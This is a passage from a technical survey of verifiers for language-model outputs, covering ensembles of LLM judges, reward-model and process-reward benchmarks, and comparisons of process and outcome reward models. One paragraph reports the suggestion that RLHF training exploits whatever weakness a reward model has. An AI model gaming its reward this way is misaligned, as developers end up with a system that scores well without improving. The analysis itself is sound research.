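| Repeats all of A's errors and adds others | 0.119 | 0.531 | 0.446 | 0.034 |

The third B shares more errors with A than the copying B does, yet it adds information, because A is right whenever the two disagree. To use this information, an ensemble would have to treat B's rejection of a candidate that A accepts as evidence that the candidate is correct. If B were used to break ties between two candidates that A accepts, it would pick the correct one only 44 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A fitted model would give this B a negative weight, whereas a plain average of the two verdicts would do worse than A alone. The case is extreme, but it shows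 why an improvement in log-loss does not guarantee that every way of combining the verifiers will benefit.

Turkmen and colleagues also prove that when errors are independent, the best ensemble of a given size consists of the most accurate models, so correlation is the only reason to prefer a weaker one. Their selection method, Greedy MI, starts with the most informative model and repeatedly adds the one with the largest estimated $I(Y; X_j \mid X_S)$.

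They tested it on 12 LLM judges, each of which assessed whether proposed answers to medical exam questions were right, over 8,366 items. With five judges, Greedy MI had an error rate of 16.3 per cent, against 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate judges, a difference of about 12 items in each test set of roughly 1,670. The gap was similar on general-knowledge questions with six judges, at 14.1 against 14.9 per cent.

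The models each method chose are more instructive than the small gains. Ranking by accuracy filled the ensemble with OpenAI models, whose errors were highly correlated. An older rule, which subtracts redundancy from accuracy and leaves out the error term, penalised redundancy too heavily. After GPT-5-chat, which was right 83 per cent of the time, it added two models that were right only 66 and 67 per cent of the time, because they disagreed with the first. The same rule would give the copying B in the table a score of −0.231, although no verifier can add less than zero information. Greedy MI chose GPT-4.1 and then strong models from three other developers.

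These quantities get harder to estimate as the ensemble grows. Turkmen and colleagues counted how often each combination of verdicts occurred, but 12 yes-or-no judges can produce 4,096 combinations, and the study had about 6,700 items. Many combinations were rare or absent. On the general-knowledge questions, the error rate with all 13 judges was about 17.1 per cent, three percentage points higher than with the best six. More verdicts cannot reduce the true information, so the higher error rate reflects poor estimates of how to combine them. Hu and colleagues guard against this problem by subtracting a multiple of the standard error from each estimate before choosing the next verifier, so a verifier gets credit only for a gain that the data clearly support.

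A verifier's contribution also depends on the order in which a developer considers the verifiers. If the copying B comes first, it provides 0.119 bits and A adds 0.159. If A comes first, it provides all 0.278 bits and B adds nothing. For this reason, Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues report two figures for each retriever: the information it adds given all the others, and its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over every possible order. For the copying B these are 0 and 0.059 bits. The Shapley value divides credit fairly among the members of an ensemble, but a developer deciding whether to include B needs the first figure, because removing B would lose no information.

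## What reward model benchmarks measure

Measuring what a verifier adds requires scores from several verifiers on the same candidates, but most published figures come from benchmarks that test one verifier at a time. In a preference benchmark, the verifier picks the best of two or more answers to a prompt. In a step benchmark, it finds the first mistake in a solution or judges individual steps. Developers often use these scores to choose a verifier for best-of-N selection or training, which assumes that benchmark accuracy carries over to those uses.

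### Picking the best answer

Many verifiers on preference benchmarks are reward models trained on pairs of answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training usually follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ depends on their rewards $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\right]\right)}$$

The modelled probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves it unchanged, so training does not require the model to score answers to different prompts on a common scale. Preference benchmarks also compare answers to the same prompt, and usually count an item as correct if the preferred answer gets the highest reward.

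*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the format that later benchmarks followed, with 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with one chosen and one rejected answer. In some items, the chosen answer is working code and the rejected one has a bug. RM-Bench has 1,327 items and tests whether a verifier detects a subtle error when the wrong answer has the more attractive style. JudgeBench, made for LLM judges, pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question. Random choice scores 50 per cent on all three benchmarks.

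Adding wrong answers makes the task harder. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has three rejected answers for most prompts, which lowers chance accuracy to 25 per cent. Leading models from the first RewardBench scored at least 20 points lower on the new one. About 70 per cent of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users, so they are less likely to be in verifiers' training data.

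The source of the labels depends on the domain. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. For precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, a program checks the answer. For maths, the team took provisional labels from a majority vote, then checked every item by hand. The "ties" domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The verifier must rank every right answer above every wrong one, and its score is higher if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

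Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, has the highest score in the paper, 84.1. This is an unweighted average over six domains that differ widely in difficulty. The model scored 98.4 at spotting off-topic answers, 77.6 on maths and 66.3 on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored lower overall (79.5) but higher on maths (89.8). A developer who needed a maths verifier would therefore have done better with Gemini than with the top-scoring model. Scores from different papers may also cover different items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the ties domain, uses 500 of the remaining items to develop its method and tests on the other 1,263.

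*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark closer to how developers use verifiers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training in which a reward model stands in for human raters. One half of PPE consists of 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The other half has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers from a single generator, and an answer check labels every answer. Each prompt's answers therefore form a candidate pool for best-of-N. This half includes only prompts that the generator got right between roughly 10 and 90 per cent of the time, since selection matters little outside that range.

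The benchmark's two halves measure different things. One is based on human votes, which may favour an answer for its tone or layout, while the other is based only on correctness. On the votes, an ensemble of LLM judges scored highest at 68.6 per cent, about one percentage point above the best single judge. On pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the best verifier was the reward model Athene-RM-70B, which picked the correct answer 69 per cent of the time.

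### Finding the wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems that range from GSM8K to mathematical olympiads. For each solution, the verifier must identify the first wrong step or report that there are no errors. Three experts with doctoral-level training labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts and kept the solution only if three gave the same label. This rule excluded about 30 per cent of the solutions, so the benchmark probably contains too few cases on which experts are unsure.

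The metric, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions, $a_f$, and accuracy on sound ones, $a_s$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f + a_s}$$

A verifier that accepts everything gets all sound solutions right and all faulty ones wrong, and its F1 is 0. Real verifiers can come close to this. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, trained versions of a PRM on different amounts of data and reported both accuracies. On the hardest problems, the version trained on 40 per cent of the data located the mistake in 12.4 per cent of faulty solutions and passed 83.4 per cent of sound ones:

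$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 12.4 \times 83.4}{12.4 + 83.4} = 21.6$$

The version trained on 80 per cent of the data scored 28.2 and 44.0, for an F1 of 34.4. A simple average would reverse the order, with 47.9 for the first version and 36.1 for the second. F1 penalises a gap between the two scores, which makes sense for a verifier used alone. In an ensemble, a verifier with unequal scores may be more useful than its F1 suggests, for example if it rarely rejects a solution but is nearly always right when it does.

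The chance level depends on the number of steps. A solution with five steps has six possible labels, so a random guess is right about one time in six. At the average solution lengths that Zheng and colleagues report, guessing gives an F1 of roughly 16 on GSM8K, 10 or 11 on the two olympiad-level subsets, and about 13 overall.

When a solution contains an error, ProcessBench gives a PRM credit only if it locates the first wrong step, which best-of-N selection does not require. A PRM that gives candidate B in the lamp problem a low score at the second step instead of the first gets no credit, although best-of-N would still reject candidate B. ProcessBench also requires a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5, while Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for two PRMs by their F1 on GSM8K. Best-of-N only compares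 scores with each other, so a badly chosen threshold can greatly lower a PRM's F1 without affecting its selections.

In the 2024 results, OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to criticise each solution, scored 87.9, and the best PRM scored 56.5. PRMs have improved since. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM without any known answers, and it scored 67.5. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which Alibaba's team trained on many step labels, was still the strongest model overall in the September 2026 comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

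Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBench* around types of error, which ProcessBench does not record. They took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o insert a particular fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or a circular argument. A separate set of correct solutions tests whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer. The benchmark has 6,216 items in nine categories. Volunteers checked a tenth of them and judged over 92 per cent of the modifications to be correct and reasonable.

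The metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for wrong steps. Both are the ordinary classification F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, unlike ProcessBench's F1, so the two benchmarks' scores are not on the same scale. Random guessing scores 50, and people scored 83.8. Many PRMs approved almost every step. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5 per cent of correct steps but rejected only 21.2 per cent of wrong ones.

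PRMBench also counts a redundant step as a fault, even if the step is true. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 49.0 in this category, about the same as guessing, and 78.5 on false statements made with confidence. The PRM was trained on labels for correctness, so its low redundancy score is partly due to the benchmark's different standard and does not imply that the model would pick wrong answers.

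For agents, a "step" is an action such as a call to a search tool or a file system. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains 984 items built from four existing agent benchmarks. Each item has the history so far, a correct action and a plausible wrong one. Some wrong actions come from offline sampling, in which a model proposes one action at some point in a reference solution, and the proposal is used as the wrong action if it differs from the reference. This isolates a single mistake, but the proposed action may also be valid. The others come from online sampling, in which the agent works freely until it fails, and a language model then marks the first wrong action and writes a correction. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 voted on the labels, and people checked some of the disputed ones. In a sample of 100 approved items, people agreed with the labels on 96.

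A PRM that the team trained on part of the data from two of the four sources had the best average accuracy, at 78.6 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 75.1 and GPT-5 scored 74.4. The PRM's lead comes entirely from the items based on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one of those two sources, where it scored 86.4. GPT-5 scored 44.1 on these items and Claude Haiku 45.9, both below chance. On the other three sources, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku average about 85 per cent and the trained PRM 76. The two models' low BFCL scores are odd because both had helped to approve the labels. The labels in this subset may follow a convention that a verifier has to learn.

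| Benchmark | Items | Metric | Chance | Highest score in the paper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | accuracy | 25% (except ties) | 84.1 (Skywork-Reward-V2) | Malik and colleagues |
| PPE, human votes | 16,038 pairs | accuracy | 50% | 68.6 (ensemble of LLM judges) | Frick and colleagues |
| PPE, correctness | 2,555 pools of 32 | accuracy on pairs | 50% | 69 (Athene-RM-70B) | Frick and colleagues |
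| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | F1 | about 13 | 87.9 (o1-mini) | Zheng and colleagues |
| PRMBench | 6,216 solutions | PRMScore | 50 | 68.8 (Gemini 2.0 Thinking, o1-mini) | Song and colleagues |
| ToolPRMBench | 984 pairs of actions | accuracy | 50% | 78.6 (the team's own PRM) | Li and colleagues |

Except for ToolPRMBench, these results are from 2024 and 2025, and the best general models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

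### Whether the scores predict later results

The largest test of whether reward model benchmarks predict best-of-N performance is by Malik and colleagues. They used Tulu 3 8B to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven downstream benchmarks in maths, coding, general knowledge and instruction following, then used each of 113 reward models to select an answer to each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average accuracy of the answers it selected. Scores in RewardBench 2's maths domain predicted accuracy on maths and coding tasks particularly well.

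However, the 113 models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A developer usually chooses among models near the top, where the differences are smaller. Frick and colleagues tested this situation with nine popular reward models, most of which had done well on the first RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 answers by Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-ranked one and used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator to favour the higher-scoring answer. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the nine resulting generators and three unmodified models.

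Accuracy on PPE's human votes correlated at 0.77 with the final ratings, but with only nine models the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many metrics and domains, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. Among these nine models, higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to go with worse final ratings. Four of the nine generators were rated slightly below the Llama model they started from, though the differences were within the margin of error. A reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings somewhat better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. The team suggests that training exploits whatever weakness a reward model has.

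Benchmark scores predict a generator's performance less reliably when the reward model steers reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that rewards the generator for answers it generates during training. RewardBench 2 could identify the poor reward models, but models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good generators. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the generator at all. These had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the generator was a Tulu model, although both families descend from the same base model. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The team found the same pattern with other benchmarks and advises developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe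 to their own generator rather than use the top model itself.

For step benchmarks, the evidence is thinner and less favourable. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs select from pools of eight solutions, then compared the PRMs' ranking by selection accuracy with their ranking by PRMScore. Somers' D, which runs from −1 if two rankings disagree on every pair of models to 1 if they agree on every pair, was −0.05, so the rankings disagreed on about half the pairs. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMScore, 47.0, but the second-best selection accuracy. Song and colleagues conclude that PRMs can pick right answers without recognising faulty steps. However, the seven selection accuracies all fell between 72.7 and 75.1 per cent, so random variation could have changed their order even if step accuracy mattered.

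Other comparisons point the same way: large gaps on step benchmarks shrink in use.

- Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, trained PRMs on the same 80,000 solutions with different labels. Two of them were 10.8 points apart on PRMBench (38.8 and 49.6) but only 1.8 points apart in selection on 500 MATH problems (45.4 and 47.2 per cent), or nine problems.
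- Sun and colleagues reported a ProcessBench F1 of 53.0 for their PRM and 28.9 for one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels. In best-of-N selection, their PRM was only comparable to or somewhat better than PRMs trained on labelled steps.
- In the Alibaba team's experiment with three kinds of label, the PRM with the best F1 was slightly the worst at selection.

Part of the reason is that the two tests use different standards for a good solution. Zheng and colleagues found mistakes in 3.5 per cent of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and in 51.8 per cent of those on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset. A PRM that rejects one of these flawed solutions scores higher on ProcessBench but may score lower on a best-of-N test that checks only final answers. This difference also gives developers a reason to tune PRMs towards outcome scoring, which the next section examines.

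ToolPRMBench is a partial exception. Li and colleagues used different models to guide best-of-8 search on two agent benchmarks and report a strong positive correlation between search performance and ToolPRMBench accuracy, though they give no coefficient in the text. Models with accuracy below 50 per cent often made the agent worse. Because ToolPRMBench was built partly from the same two benchmarks, the result shows that its scores predict search performance on familiar tasks, but not how well they do so on others.

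A PRM that scores higher on a benchmark can also be a worse source of rewards in training. Rahman and colleagues compared a PRM that gives only a verdict on each step with one that writes out its reasoning first. The verdict-only PRM had the higher F1 on ProcessBench, 67.5 against 65.7. But when each PRM was used to train a 7-billion-parameter maths model, the model trained with the verdict-only PRM did worse on all six tests, with an average accuracy of 44.1 per cent against 47.4. One likely reason is that the reward was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, whereas ProcessBench measures whether the PRM finds the first wrong step. This is a single pair of verifiers, but it shows why a two-point difference in F1 is a poor basis for choosing a reward.

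### Equal scores and different errors

Even if a benchmark perfectly predicted how well each verifier would do alone, a developer could not use it to decide which verifiers to combine. The copying and independent versions of verifier B in the previous section would rank equally on any leaderboard, but only the independent version adds information to verifier A.

On RewardBench 2, the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B and Claude Opus 4, used as an LLM judge, both average 76.5. Their domain scores suggest that they differ somewhat, since Claude is 8.6 points ahead on factual questions and INF-ORM is 6.9 points ahead on safety. On precise instructions, both score 41.9 per cent, or about 67 of 160 items, but the scores don't show whether they got the same items right. If they did, using both adds no right answers that either one alone would miss, but if they succeeded on entirely different items,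 at least one of them is right on 134 of the 160.

In general, if two verifiers have accuracies $p$ and $q$, the share of items on which at least one is right can lie anywhere in this range:

$$\max(p, q) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one right}) \;\le\; \min(1,\, p+q)$$

For the 160 items, the range is 42 to 84 per cent, and independent errors would give 66 per cent. The published averages are compatible with any value in this range. Breaking the results down by domain or error type narrows the range but does not remove it, because two verifiers can fail on different items within the same category.

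A table of which items each verifier got right would show how much their errors overlap, but not how much information they add to each other, because an ensemble also uses how far apart each verifier scores the candidates. To run the tests in the previous section, an outsider would need every verifier's raw score for every candidate in a shared pool, along with the candidate's correctness, its final answer, and the problem and generator it came from. The data should also include the score of each step for PRMs and repeated runs for LLM judges.

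PPE's correctness half already provides suitable pools. Scoring its 81,760 answers with twenty verifiers would produce about 1.6 million numbers, which is a small file. However, its labels come only from checking answers. ProcessBench has expert labels for steps, but its items are separate solutions to judge rather than pools to choose from. If experts labelled the steps in even a few hundred of PPE's maths pools, researchers could use the same candidates to measure the information a verifier adds about both final answers and reasoning.

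## Process reward models compared with outcome reward models

An ORM and a PRM take the same input, a problem and a solution, so the ORM is the first verifier a PRM has to improve on. How much their scores can differ depends on what each model learns to predict.

### The same target at the last step

Take a solution with $T$ steps, and let $y_{1:t}$ be the first $t$ of them. A soft rollout label for step $t$ is the share of sampled continuations that reach the right answer, so on average it equals

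$$V_t = P(Y = 1 \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the final answer is right. At the last step there is nothing left to continue. The label is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is also the ORM's label. With unlimited data and a large enough model, the PRM's last score and the ORM's score would be the same function of the text, and neither would add information to the other.

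PRM and ORM targets can also be close at earlier steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their ORM to predict the outcome of the full solution at every token. That outcome is a single sample of $V_t$, whereas a rollout label averages several. If the true chance of success is 0.5, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 and an average of eight has one of 0.18. Rollouts therefore give the PRM less noisy labels for roughly the same quantity, as long as the model that writes the continuations resembles the generator. Hard labels differ more before the last step, because they record whether any continuation succeeds. With eight continuations and a true chance of 0.25, at least one succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

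If an ORM and a rollout-trained PRM start from the same base model and the same solutions, any systematic difference between them must come from these denser labels or from how the PRM's step scores are combined. Combining the scores can make the ranking of solutions worse. Each $V_t$ already reflects every step so far, so multiplying the values counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose a sound solution with a difficult start scores 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, while a flawed one scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The flawed solution scores higher by product (0.22 against 0.21) and by minimum (0.5 against 0.4), although its last score is far lower.

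Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba make this argument for using the last score of a rollout-trained PRM, but their detailed results are mixed. For three published PRMs trained by *Math-Shepherd*'s method, selecting by the last score was 0.1, 0.3 and 1.8 points less accurate than selecting by the product of the step scores. One possible reason is that a real PRM's last score is noisy, so the earlier scores help even though they estimate nearly the same thing.

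Human step labels instead indicate whether the reasoning so far is sound. For candidate C in the lamp problem, the ORM's label is 1 and the human label for the faulty step is 0. A PRM trained on human labels can therefore add information about the reasoning even to a perfect ORM, but not about the final answer.

A verifier can also learn to check steps without step labels. Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter ORM each solution one step at a time, as if each partial solution were complete. Its F1 on ProcessBench was 38.9, higher than seven smaller PRMs in the comparison but far below the 78.3 of their own 72-billion-parameter PRM. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write out its reasoning, a verdict on each step and a verdict on the final outcome, but rewards only the outcome verdict. Careful step checks tend to improve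 that verdict, so training reinforces them. With 3,200 labelled solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 85.2.

### The case for step labels in 2023

*Let's Verify Step by Step* is the main source of the view that PRMs are better than ORMs. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned both from the base GPT-4 model and used each to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem for 500 MATH problems. The PRM's choices were right on 78.2 per cent of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the pool grew, but the PRM's did not. The ORM's accuracy fell because a larger pool was more likely to contain a wrong solution that it scored above the correct ones.

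These two models had different training data. The PRM learned from PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions, while the ORM learned from 100 ordinary samples per problem, a set about ten times larger. The team therefore ran a controlled comparison with small models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- step labels from the large PRM, up to the first mistake;
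- one label per solution from the large PRM, which was "correct" only if it found no bad step;
- one label per solution from checking the final answer.

In best-of-500 selection, the PRM trained on step labels did best at every amount of training data. The ORM trained on the large PRM's judgements came second, ahead of the ORM trained on final answers. Part of the PRM's advantage therefore came from cleaner labels, since an answer check marks solutions like candidate C as correct. The rest came from labels that show where the first mistake is. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment, because most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere and an ORM learns little from a label that marks one more of them as wrong.

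The earlier DeepMind study by Uesato and colleagues found similar accuracy on GSM8K with process and outcome labels. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to that study's much smaller number of step labels. In their own small-model experiments, a PRM trained on a little data did about as well as an ORM trained on a lot, but the PRM did better whenever both had the same amount.

The team tested the large models on unfamiliar problems from recent American school exams and mathematics competitions (AMC), published after the models' pretraining data was collected. Each method chose from 100 solutions per question.

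| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam and beat the ORM by about 21 questions overall. The ORM did worse than the vote on all three AP exams and finished ahead of it overall only because of the AMC. The ORM is therefore a weak baseline outside competition maths, and the PRM's lead might have been smaller against a better one.

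### PRMs that behave like ORMs

By January 2025, a strong ORM could match a strong PRM. Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM and an ORM from Alibaba's Qwen family, each with 72 billion parameters. They tested best-of-8 selection on seven maths benchmarks. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the PRM averaged 69.3 per cent and the ORM 68.9. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, the PRM averaged 70.7 and the ORM 70.8. With 64 candidates and six benchmarks, the ORM led by 60.5 to 59.2, but its lead came from four problems on the small AIME 2024 competition set. Without AIME, the PRM was ahead by about one point. The ORM came from an earlier project, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the training labels.

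Zhang and colleagues also argue that developers had been turning PRMs into ORMs. Best-of-N tests check only final answers, so tuning a PRM to do well on them favours judging the answer over judging the steps. To look for this, the team had several PRMs score every step of eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, then counted how often the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer. The share was over 40 per cent for four PRMs: Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM. If the lowest score fell on a random step, the share for an eight-step solution would be 12.5 per cent. The position of the lowest score matters because that score has the most influence on a solution's rank when step scores are combined by taking their minimum or product.

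The team's own two PRMs had much lower shares. Tuning may explain the high shares, but there are other possible explanations. When a solution is heading for a wrong answer, its chance of success falls with each step and is lowest at the end, when it can no longer recover. A good rollout-trained PRM would therefore often give its lowest score to the last step of a wrong solution, even without tuning for best-of-N. Both versions of EurusPRM derive their step scores from a model trained on whole-solution labels, so they were outcome-based from the start. Zhang and colleagues did not measure any PRM before and after tuning, so their figures cannot explain why these four PRMs often behave like ORMs.

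The same four PRMs were poor at detecting bad reasoning behind a right answer, where a PRM has the best chance of adding something to an ORM. ProcessBench's four subsets contain a total of 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step. The four PRMs found the first wrong step in 14 to 22 per cent of these solutions. The team's own PRMs found it in 56 per cent (7 billion parameters) and 66 per cent (72 billion).

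### Four kinds of verifier in 14 subjects

The most careful comparison so far is by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained discriminative and generative versions of both an ORM and a PRM from each base model. A larger reasoning model wrote the critiques used to train the generative versions. The team kept only critiques whose verdicts matched the known labels, on the whole solution for the ORM and on every step up to the first mistake for the PRM.

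In maths, the verifiers were trained on the human labels in PRM800K and chose among 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The results agreed with earlier work. The discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and both generative verifiers beat both discriminative ones. The generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM.

The team then used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, in 14 subject areas including law, health, history and engineering. The training data contained about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions, with step labels from Llama-3.1-70B. The table gives the share of test questions each verifier got right when choosing among 16 solutions. All four verifiers started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The discriminative PRM scores each solution by its lowest step score.

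| Generator | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The discriminative PRM no longer had an advantage over the discriminative ORM. Its score differs from the ORM's by −0.8 to +0.5 points, which is less than the effect of changing the PRM's training settings. The generative ORM was best with every generator, by 2 to 5 points. Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the generative PRM is not competitive is stronger than the table supports. The generative PRM scored below both discriminative models with three generators and above both with the other two, and its average over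 all five is about the same as theirs. It lagged more clearly when there were fewer candidates.

The generative ORM also used far more compute. It wrote ten critiques of each solution and took 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 seconds for either discriminative model. The comparison does not show how well the discriminative verifiers could have done with a hundred times more compute, for example by using a larger base model or more candidates.

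Another result fits the idea that step labels help mainly by being denser. When the team trained verifiers on a single subject instead of all 14, both discriminative models got much worse. The ORM's performance fell slightly more than the PRM's, so the extra labels per solution helped more when there was less data.

### Recovery, label noise and length

Lee and colleagues offer three explanations for the PRMs' weaker results outside maths. The first is that a solution can contain a mistake and later correct it. PRM training usually assumes that nothing after the first mistake can be right, so a PRM tends to reject such a solution even if its final answer is correct. The team tested this on the 15.3 per cent of ProcessBench solutions that have a wrong step but a right answer, and both PRMs did particularly poorly. Moving from a 1.5-billion-parameter to a 7-billion-parameter base model improved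 the ORMs but made the PRMs worse.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 521 solutions, but they count a PRM as failing when it accepts one, whereas Lee and colleagues count it as failing when it rejects one. The set includes both solutions that correct an earlier error and solutions that reach the right answer by luck, as candidate C does. A PRM should reject the lucky ones, even though doing so lowers its accuracy in a test based on final answers. Testing the two groups separately would show how much of the PRMs' lost accuracy comes from wrongly rejecting solutions that correct their errors.

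The team tested whether the ORMs did well on this set simply by recognising right answers. They replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and kept the final step. The ORMs' scores fell sharply, and the larger models' scores fell more, so the ORMs were using the reasoning as well as the answer.

The second explanation is label noise. Experts in law or medicine are expensive, so a language model labelled the MMLU-Pro steps. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K, the discriminative PRM got much worse at judging GSM8K solutions, while the generative PRM was less affected. They also replaced about 60 per cent of the MMLU-Pro step labels using Gemini 2.0 Flash. In best-of-16 selection, this raised the discriminative PRM's score from 65.6 to 66.6 per cent, compared with 65.4 for the ORM. With two or four candidates, it made the PRM slightly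 worse. Better labels might restore a small lead for the PRM, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

For the generative PRM, the labels caused a different problem. The team discarded a critique if any of its step verdicts disagreed with the labels, so critiques of long solutions, which have more verdicts, were more likely to be discarded. The team kept only 28 per cent of the critiques, mostly of short solutions, compared with 51 per cent for the generative ORM. In engineering, it kept only 13.5 per cent. The generative PRM also tended to help least in subjects where the training solutions differed most in length from the test solutions, with a correlation of −0.63. But relaxing the filter reduced the mismatch in length by about a third and raised best-of-16 accuracy by only 0.6 points, less than one would expect if the mismatch were the main cause.

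The third explanation is that a PRM's errors accumulate over a long solution. Lee and colleagues support it with a theorem, which assumes that a correct final step implies that every earlier step is correct. The true chance $f$ that the solution is correct is then a product,

$$f = \prod_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the chance that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are. The PRM estimates each factor as $\hat{u}_t$ and multiplies the estimates, so the error in the logarithm of its score is a sum:

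$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right)$$

The theorem makes three more assumptions about the random part of these step errors. Their average variance is at least $\sigma^2$. Errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and the covariance of closer ones is no lower than $-\rho$. Finally, $\sigma^2 > 2k\rho$, which means that neighbouring errors do not cancel each other out too much. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. The variances contribute at least $\sigma^2 T$. Each step has at most $k$ earlier neighbours within range, so the covariances can subtract at most $2k\rho T$. Therefore

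$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

Sampling a critique in a generative PRM adds further variance $\tau^2$ at each step, so the bound becomes $(\sigma^2 + \tau^2 - 2k\rho)T$. For example, if $\sigma^2 = 0.04$ and errors are uncorrelated, a typical PRM score is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 after four steps and 2.2 after sixteen.

The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives a bound that does not depend on $T$ because it assumes that the ORM's error does not grow with length. However, long solutions may well be harder for an ORM to judge too. The PRM theorem also relies on an assumption that the first explanation contradicts, since a solution that recovers from a mistake has a correct final step and an incorrect earlier one. Moreover, the PRM theorem concerns products of step scores, while the main experiments use the minimum, and it describes the size of the errors, not their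 effect on the ranking of candidates.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became considerably worse than the ORMs at judging whether the answer was right. Across subjects, the generative PRM helped less where solutions were longer on average (a correlation of −0.61), but for the discriminative PRM the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). If accumulated error were the discriminative PRM's main problem, using only its last score should help, because that avoids combining scores. But selecting by the last score was 0.3 to 1.5 points less accurate than selecting by the product of the scores, with all five generators. This result is not decisive, because training stopped at the first mistake and the PRM therefore had little training in scoring later steps.

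### Rivals in every comparison

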